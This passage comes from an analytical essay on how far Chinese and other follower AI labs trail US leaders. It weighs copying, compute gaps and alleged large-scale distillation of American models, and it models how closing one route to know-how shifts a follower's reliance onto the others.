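In Raschka's figures, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out, nearly three times as far as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Amazon can hire from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google without asking anyone to change country, and it has far more chips than Moonshot. If a follower's lag depended mainly on access to leading researchers, Amazon should be ahead of Moonshot. But this compares only two companies, and Amazon may not have tried as hard, since it already sells Anthropic's models.

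### Copying against a tenfold compute gap

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) is the best general attempt to weigh these explanations against one another. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The essay considers whether such labs could make up a tenfold gap by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps the poorer lab more than the richer one.

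Epoch AI doubts that a lab short of compute can consistently innovate faster than labs with more, because testing ideas takes compute and the richest labs can also pay for the best researchers. Scaling laws, modern language models and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI. A shortage does force a lab to use compute efficiently, and DeepSeek produced some excellent ideas that way.

The essay counts hiring, gossip and reconstruction from public hints as copying, and doesn't separate them. Copying can be quick. DeepMind showed what AlphaFold 2 could do in late 2020 but published the details only in July 2021. By then a small academic team that knew little more than the outline of the design had built a rival, probably using about half as much compute. It scored about 80 on a measure of accuracy where AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Several labs likewise produced reasoning models within months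 of OpenAI's o1.

This probably isn't enough to close a tenfold gap. A follower that learned everything about a new model on its release date would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Leaders also learn from followers by reading their papers, studying their open models and hiring their staff. And MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. If they had learned what works by copying, they could have skipped many of those experiments.

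The measured lag allows a rough check. RAND's estimates of progress in algorithms and compute combine to a factor of 15 a year. If a follower had methods as good as the leader's and a tenth of the compute, it should be

$$12 \times \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 15} \approx 10 \text{ months}$$

behind. The average lag that Mozilla cites is about four months, which at the same pace corresponds to a gap of only

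$$15^{4/12} \approx 2.5.$$

Copied methods alone can't explain the remaining factor of four, because a lab that copied everything would only match the leader's efficiency. Either the follower has an advantage that the leader lacks, or the gap is smaller than it looks, and both are plausible. The difference in compute for individual training runs is smaller than the difference in total spending. Leaders also hold back some of their best models, so the true lag may be longer than it appears. If it is seven months, only a factor of two is left to explain.

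Copying may still matter a great deal within those ten months, since a follower with a tenth of the compute and outdated methods would be much further behind. But stolen methods are a poor explanation of how well followers do with so few chips, which is the surprising result that makes people suspect theft.

### The dispute over distillation

Distillation is a better candidate for explaining followers' progress, because it lets a follower learn from a stronger model that the leader has already paid to train. The leader can't get the same benefit in return. Epoch AI thinks distillation might cut the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of skills, though probably not tenfold. The evidence is patchy. A 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1 itself. A 1.5-billion-parameter version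 scored 28.9%. That training used about four billion tokens. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude, if each of its alleged ten million exchanges ran to about 10,000 tokens.

The US government goes much further. In September 2026, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". They wrote that it made development significantly faster and cheaper, but did not estimate how much faster.

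The agencies name 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used to train R1 and V3, but at most three of them existed when DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. GPT-5 and Grok 4, for example, came out that summer. DeepSeek may have used the later models for updated versions of R1 and V3, but they can't explain the original release that alarmed people.

If true, the accusation against Moonshot is more telling. The agencies say Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 became available around 9 June 2026, and Moonshot was promoting Kimi K3 at a conference in Shanghai on 17 July. A recruit could not serve out a notice period, join a new lab and get her methods into a finished model in under six weeks.

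The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) reached a similar conclusion in November, finding that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models. It also found that American firms help supply the data used to train Chinese models. This is another lawful route, and it may also spread know-how, because a company that prepares training data for a leading AI developer learns what kind of data that developer wants.

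China's commerce ministry rejected the claims as groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, according to Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times. The point about American companies has some merit. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models.

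Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). The documents show that distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, has become ordinary. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had a smaller OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's models. They warned in the same paper that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

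Reuters also reported disagreement about how much distillation matters. An American official said Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. They didn't say where those advances came from. A lab can improve its engineering on its own, by reading papers or by hiring someone from OpenAI, so their account allows for a large contribution from know-how carried by people.

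The official's view is hard to reconcile with how reasoning models work. To get a model to reason well in many settings, a lab usually has to run large-scale reinforcement learning with its own problems and grading software. Distilled answers are a good start but don't replace that work. The two insiders are probably closer to the truth, though they also had an interest in making Chinese labs look inventive.

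Whichever side is right, distillation leaves less of the follower's progress for people, leaks and theft to explain. If the fivefold private gain in the earlier estimate came entirely from distillation, shared progress would be 24% of the follower's growth. People, leaks and theft would then explain 2% to 12% of that growth, assuming they account for a tenth to a half of shared progress.

### When one route replaces another

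A share of progress isn't the same as a counterfactual delay, because a follower that loses one source of know-how will use the others more. Suppose that a follower could learn a certain method through its own research, from public material, or from people and leaks. On its own, the first route would take 12 months on average and each of the others six. If each route is equally likely to succeed in any month, the average wait until one of them does is

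$$\frac{1}{\frac{1}{12} + \frac{1}{6} + \frac{1}{6}} = 2.4 \text{ months}.$$

People and leaks deliver the method first in 40% of cases, but closing that route raises the average wait only from 2.4 months to 4, a delay of 1.6 months. Closing the public route instead has the same effect. Closing both leaves the follower with only its own research and raises the wait to 12 months. That delay of 9.6 months is three times the sum of the two separate delays.

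These numbers are invented, but they show why evidence that a method arrived with a recruit tells us so little about how much difference the recruit made. They also fit some real cases. DeepSeek's staff, mostly trained in China, kept up with Moonshot, whose founder had trained in America. In East Germany, stolen technology partly replaced research that the country would otherwise have done itself.

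Conversely, if a government blocks distillation, followers will have more reason to recruit and to spy. American export controls already seem to have had a similar effect. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation appeals to Chinese developers because a team short of computing power can reuse one expensive answer many times, as AsiaOne reports.

Routes can also depend on one another. A follower that has collected millions of Claude's answers still needs someone who knows how to build the reinforcement learning stage that comes next. How easily one route can replace another probably varies by method, since a simple idea can arrive by almost any route but a skill that takes years to learn has few substitutes.

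### The case for a larger share

No estimate can include a theft that nobody has discovered. In Mertens and colleagues' equation, a stolen method that only the thief used would appear in the thief's company factor or as one unusually good model. If the method spread to other labs, it would count as shared progress, and the data would look the same as if every lab had found it honestly.

However, the upper limit doesn't depend on detection. If the follower in the first row of the table had secretly stolen all of its shared progress, theft would explain 30% of its growth. A much higher share would require changing the other numbers, and there are reasonable arguments for changing all of them.

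Compute may grow more slowly. The US government said in November 2026 that it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips. If a Chinese lab's compute grows only tenfold in a period when efficiency improves 7.5-fold, methods account for nearly half of its progress, and if its compute stops growing, they account for all of it.

Leaders may publish even less, which would make people and leaks matter more to followers. In the example with three routes, closing off people and leaks delayed the follower by 1.6 months when public material was available. Without public material, the follower waits four months with people and leaks and 12 months without them, so the same recruits and gossip save eight months.

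A single secret may also matter more than everything else together. Suppose that a leader finds a method that makes training ten times as efficient, keeps it quiet, and loses it to a follower that would not have found it for years. If the follower's compute also grew tenfold and half of its shared progress came through the same channels, they would explain

$$\frac{1 + 0.438}{1 + 0.875 + 1} \approx 50\%$$

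of its growth. This is the situation that Aschenbrenner had in mind, and nothing in the data to March 2025 shows that it can't happen.

Reasoning models are the closest thing to a real test of how much these channels help followers. Epoch AI treats them as a possible exception to its rule that better methods seldom make up for a tenfold gap in compute. It roughly estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the compute OpenAI had used for o1. OpenAI kept its first reasoning model private for about ten months. Despite staff departures and the Q* story, no other lab released a comparable model until OpenAI had announced o1.

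That suggests people carried too little information, too slowly, to give away one of the most valuable methods of the period. This isn't conclusive, because a competitor could have learned a good deal and still needed the ten months to build something with it. Epoch AI reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced reasoning models about two weeks after the announcement. If the rumour is true, either the method was very easy to copy once OpenAI had shown that it worked, or Anthropic already knew more about it than OpenAI wanted.
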